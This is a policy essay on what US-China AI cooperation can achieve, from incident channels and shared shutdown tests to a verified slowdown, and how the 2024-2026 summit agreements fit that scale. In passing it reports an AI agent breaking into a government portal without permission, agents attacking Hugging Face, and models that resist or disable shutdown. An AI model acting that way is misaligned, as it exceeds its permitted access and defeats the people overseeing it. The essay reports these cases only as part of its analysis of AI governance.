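The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has compiled a memo of Chinese statements, the kind of evidence people use for the first argument. The October 2026 version has thirteen entries, which MIRI offers as proof of a "desire to coordinate on the problem of AI". A hopeful reader could easily conclude from the quotations that China would accept a slowdown, though MIRI doesn't claim this or write out the four steps.

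The officials in the memo mostly ask for rules and talks. Premier Li Qiang, for example, said in July 2025 that countries should form a widely accepted governance framework "as soon as possible". The scientists use stronger language. On a panel with US Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, Zeng Yi said that nobody had a practical way to make superintelligence safe enough to avoid catastrophic risk.

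After the July version, MIRI added passages from the third AI Safety Governance Framework on self-improving AI and models that resist shutdown. These passages strengthen the case that Chinese experts see the danger, but they are not evidence of what China's leaders would give up to avoid it.

A Chinese leader accepts a specific limit in only one of the thirteen entries, which records Xi Jinping's agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Zeng signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, but as an individual.

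The quotations are good evidence that China's leaders are willing to discuss AI risk and want others to know it. They could also be useful in negotiations, since Xi has publicly asked for measures against loss of control and might find it embarrassing to reject a fair offer of such measures. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang came closest to stating a view on racing when he warned against "reckless competition among countries", which implies that he thinks some alternative would be better. He proposed rules made through the United Nations as the alternative and didn't mention slowing down.

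### The sceptics' argument

Thompson often hears the opposite argument, that America can't slow down because China won't. Sometimes the people making it first tell him that they are not experts on China. "China won't" has the same fault as the second premise of the partnership argument, because it covers every possible deal at once.

The argument also assumes that America can't slow down unless China does, which is doubtful. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the UN Security Council in September that his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Dario Amodei thinks the democracies can slow down by the length of their lead. If they are right, America can slow down somewhat whatever China does, and the argument shows at most that it can't do so for long.

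### Five kinds of cooperation

The table lists five things that China and the United States might do together, roughly from least to most burdensome for China. Here, "accidents" means disasters that neither government intends, such as a war that starts with a misunderstanding.

| Kind of cooperation | What China would give up | Is a wish to avoid accidents enough? | Does it need the fear claim? | Does it need the sacrifice claim? |
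|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | Some secrecy and some pride | Yes | No | No |
| Shared testing methods | Some know-how | Mostly | Only belief in the danger, and only for some tests | No |
| Human control of nuclear weapons decisions | Some speed in a crisis | Yes | No | Hardly |
| Limits on releasing dangerous models | Sales and influence from open models | No | No, fear of misuse would do | Yes, if America accepts limits too |
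| A verified slowdown | Growth, secrecy and perhaps a chance to overtake America | No | Yes, if it is to last | Yes, but only in a reciprocal form |

#### Incident warnings

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal without permission, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University has warned that governments could easily misread such incidents as "intentional escalation". If the portal had belonged to a Chinese ministry, officials in Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an American attack, and a phone call from Washington might have prevented that mistake.

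A government that had never worried about rogue AI would still want that call, because a human hacker using AI could cause the same confusion. But agreeing to make such calls is easier than making them. An official who reports an AI's escape from a Chinese laboratory admits a failure and tells a rival something about what Chinese models can do, so he may wait and hope that nobody notices.

#### Shared testing methods

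The two countries could agree on how to test whether a model disables its own shutdown script. China might gain more from this than it gave up, since Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that China's system for evaluating frontier risks lagged behind America's. Before the September talks, one source told Quartz (2026) that China wanted technical rather than political discussions of AI.

Government officials will want tests for escape or resistance to shutdown only if they believe these things can happen. Chinese regulators already believe this, and they don't have to be very frightened to want the tests, because companies also want agents they can stop. Test results would be harder to share than test methods, because results show how capable a model is. A detailed test of hacking skill might also help someone build a model that is better at hacking.

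#### Human control of nuclear weapons decisions

A promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons is unusual because each side has a strong reason to keep it even if the other doesn't. If a Chinese system launched a missile by mistake, America would retaliate. Xi, who likes to control important decisions himself, also has no obvious reason to hand this one to a machine. The danger is a military accident, so the promise doesn't depend on whether he fears uncontrollable AI.

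The promise would be a major concession only if China's leaders thought an attack might come too fast for anyone to answer it, since they might then want an automatic response. Outsiders also couldn't check whether the promise had much effect, because an officer who approves whatever the software recommends is technically in control. If neither government ever planned to automate the decision, the promise may be a smaller concession for China than an incident channel.

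#### Limits on release

Limits on release would require China to give up something valuable. Suppose both governments forbade companies to publish any model that gave real help in making a biological weapon. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, would have to change little. Chinese companies that publish open weights would lose users abroad, and the Chinese government would lose some of the influence that open models bring.

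Chinese officials could object that open models also help defenders. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked his company, his team couldn't use closed American models to fight back because of the models' safeguards. According to Roytburg, the team used an open Chinese model instead. At the same Council meeting, Pakistan, a founding member of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, warned against safety measures that deny technology to others.

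China's leaders could accept limits on releasing models without fearing rogue AI, simply to keep dangerous tools away from terrorists. The United States had a similar aim in May, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said talks should try to keep powerful models from non-state actors, according to Quartz. Cheating would be fairly easy to catch because a company can't publish a model in secret, though it could sell one privately.

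A limit on release is a much bigger step than the ban on using AI to make biological weapons that Amodei proposed to the Security Council. A government with no plans for such weapons gives up nothing under that ban, but it gives up sales and influence when it forbids a company to publish its best model.

### Slowing together, slowing alone and slowing first

A verified slowdown is the most demanding kind of cooperation, but people often exaggerate what China would have to want for it to work. America could try to get China to slow down in three ways, each of which requires Chinese leaders to prefer one outcome to another.

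| What America does | What China's leaders must prefer |
|---|---|
| Keeps racing and asks China to slow down | Slowing alone to both racing |
| Offers a deal that ends as soon as either side cheats | Both slowing to both racing |
| Slows down first and hopes that China follows | Both slowing to racing ahead alone |

The deal asks the least of them. To see why, assume that whatever China does, its leaders would be at least as happy with an American slowdown as with an American race. Leaders willing to slow down alone would then rank the outcomes like this:

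both slow ≥ China slows alone > both race.

They prefer both slowing to both racing, so they would also accept the deal. Leaders who would follow an American example would accept it too:

both slow > China races ahead alone ≥ both race.

But leaders can accept the deal and still refuse the other two. Leaders who want a deal but would cheat if they could, one of the three kinds described earlier, prefer both countries slowing down to both racing. They wouldn't slow down alone, and if America slowed down first, they would race ahead.

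The assumption could be wrong. Chinese companies that plan to copy American safety methods, or to train their models on the output of American models, might lose something if American laboratories slowed down. But the loss to China would probably be small compared with the benefit of catching up.

The difference matters for American policy. Suppose an American official thinks there is a 50% chance that China's leaders put development first, a 40% chance that they want a deal but would cheat, and a 10% chance that they prefer joint restraint to a lead. (These numbers are invented.) A verified offer would then have a

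40% + 10% = 50%

chance of success. Slowing down first and hoping would have a 10% chance at best, since even leaders who prefer joint restraint might not trust the Americans to continue. Asking China to slow down alone would have no chance.

Someone who favours a verified slowdown doesn't need to show that China would sacrifice its position for safety. A joint slowdown would delay some of China's growth, but under a shared limit China would still catch up with the United States. Leaders who were only moderately afraid of uncontrollable AI might accept those terms.

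However, leaders might sign only to catch up. They would then have little reason to stay in the agreement once they had caught up, and it might collapse just as both countries reached the most dangerous models. A slowdown lasting years would need leaders who still thought loss of control was a serious danger after the other benefits had gone, so in practice the argument for one depends on the fear claim too.

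It also needs inspections that work, which are a long way off. Amodei put them second in the sequence he proposed to the Security Council. Countries would start with small agreements that everyone could accept, then build ways to check each other's commitments, and finally set up a global system of alerts. China and the United States have started with the last step, an alert system, but only between the two of them.

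### The case against cheap cooperation

If a wish to avoid accidents is enough for incident warnings, sceptics can ask what such warnings achieve, since an incident channel doesn't make any model safer. Critics suspect that Beijing instead gains standing as a responsible power, and time to catch up, from cooperation that demands little of it.

There is some evidence about standing. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the two governments' 2024 talks mainly as a way to stabilise relations, much like earlier talks on climate, while the Americans were more concerned with managing risks. Roytburg observes that Xi's language about human control helped Beijing present itself as the responsible party during his visit to Washington in September 2026.

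Those earlier talks also achieved little. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, notes that the two governments held their last official dialogue in May 2024 and then went more than two years without another. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* attributes such failures partly to weak bureaucracies. A leader's endorsement "produces a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies that can evaluate models, decide which results are alarming and approve the next step.

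The worry that talks give China time to catch up is less convincing, because that happens only if the Americans wait during the talks, and they haven't. Three days before Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

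Supporters of cooperation that requires little from either side reply that the contacts are valuable in themselves. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, thinks regular work between lower-level officials can keep relations stable for longer than personal diplomacy between the two presidents can (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

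Limited cooperation can also produce knowledge that a more demanding agreement would need. Two governments can't verify a slowdown until they agree on how to measure a model's abilities, or punish cheating until they agree on what counts as cheating. Engineers would settle some of this by comparing shutdown tests for a year. Shared testing is therefore probably better preparation for a slowdown than an incident channel, which only gives officials a way to contact each other.

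The critics are right that these measures alone do little to prevent loss of control. They would do harm if politicians mistook them for a solution and stopped looking for a real one. Otherwise, their main weakness is that they may lead to nothing more, as in 2024.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States have made three AI agreements that can be placed on this scale. Each government has an interest in how people remember a summit, so a point both recorded is better evidence than one only the Americans announced.

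#### Nuclear weapons, November 2024

Xi and Biden agreed in Lima that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments described the agreement in much the same words in their summaries of the meeting. It belongs with the third kind of cooperation and is the clearest Chinese commitment so far. But it is weak evidence that China would give up an advantage, since Xi had good reasons to keep humans in charge anyway.

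#### The dialogue and the incident channel, September 2026

In May 2026 Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion and that Beijing hadn't yet answered. Bessent wanted more openness "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

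Beijing accepted within a week. AI is the seventh item in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The two governments set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a channel for AI incidents.

The White House described the agreement in almost identical terms, as quoted by ChinaTechNews, but it promised the next round of talks by November, while the Chinese promised it in November. The Americans also wrote "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, while the Chinese kept writing "AI". The White House said the two leaders had agreed to use "Super Intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

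In both passages, officials left "incident" undefined and set no deadline for reporting one. During the visit Xi spoke of guarding together against "misuse or malicious use", and Bessent's proposal concerned incidents that threaten national security. An AI agent that escaped from a laboratory and did no damage might fit neither description. The channel is a clear case of the least demanding kind of cooperation, and the dialogue could lead to shared testing if the two sides sent engineers.

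The leaders' public remarks that week differed more than the texts did. On the morning of 24 September, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed with him. A few hours later, Roytburg reports, Xi stood beside Trump and said the two countries could and should keep AI "always under human control". China's own statements are therefore better evidence of its position than Trump's account.

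#### The Shenzhen guardrails, November 2026

The Chinese and American accounts differ most about the Shenzhen meeting. Trump announced joint guardrails after meeting Xi on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they discussed superintelligence without going into what it meant. Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne.

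Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. Xinhua reports a joint decision to draw up a plan for relations between the two countries, but presents the sentence on AI as Xi's own view. The sentence mentions neither guardrails nor military AI.

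Bessent may still have been right, since Xinhua's summary is short and Xi may have agreed to something in conversation that Chinese officials preferred not to publish. But Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

Bessent spoke at one point of "any military decisions" and at another only of major operations. If the promise he described covered every military decision, it would be a greater military sacrifice than the nuclear promise, because speed matters in conventional war and an army whose officers checked every target would lose some of it. If it covered only the decision to start a major operation, it would require almost no sacrifice, because a general could give one order and leave the rest to software.

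Bessent also said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead. This fits the agreement's place on the scale, since governments find it easiest to agree on measures that do not affect the race between them.

| Agreement | American account | Chinese account | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans decide on the use of nuclear weapons | The same | Human control of nuclear weapons decisions |
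| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence" dialogue and an incident channel | An "AI" dialogue and an incident channel | Incident warnings, and possibly shared testing later |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Guardrails, with humans involved in major military operations | Xi's call for more coordination and for human control of AI | Near the nuclear promise, but vaguer |

A wish to avoid accidents is enough to motivate all three agreements, so they would look much the same whether or not China's leaders feared losing control of AI. They support the argument for partnership on warnings, tests and nuclear safeguards. None of them restricts what a company may build or publish, so they don't show whether either government would accept such a limit.

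Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they published a joint text on military AI, outsiders could see whether Bessent had described China's position correctly. But the text would be about who gives the orders in a war, and DeepSeek and OpenAI could keep training new models as fast as before.
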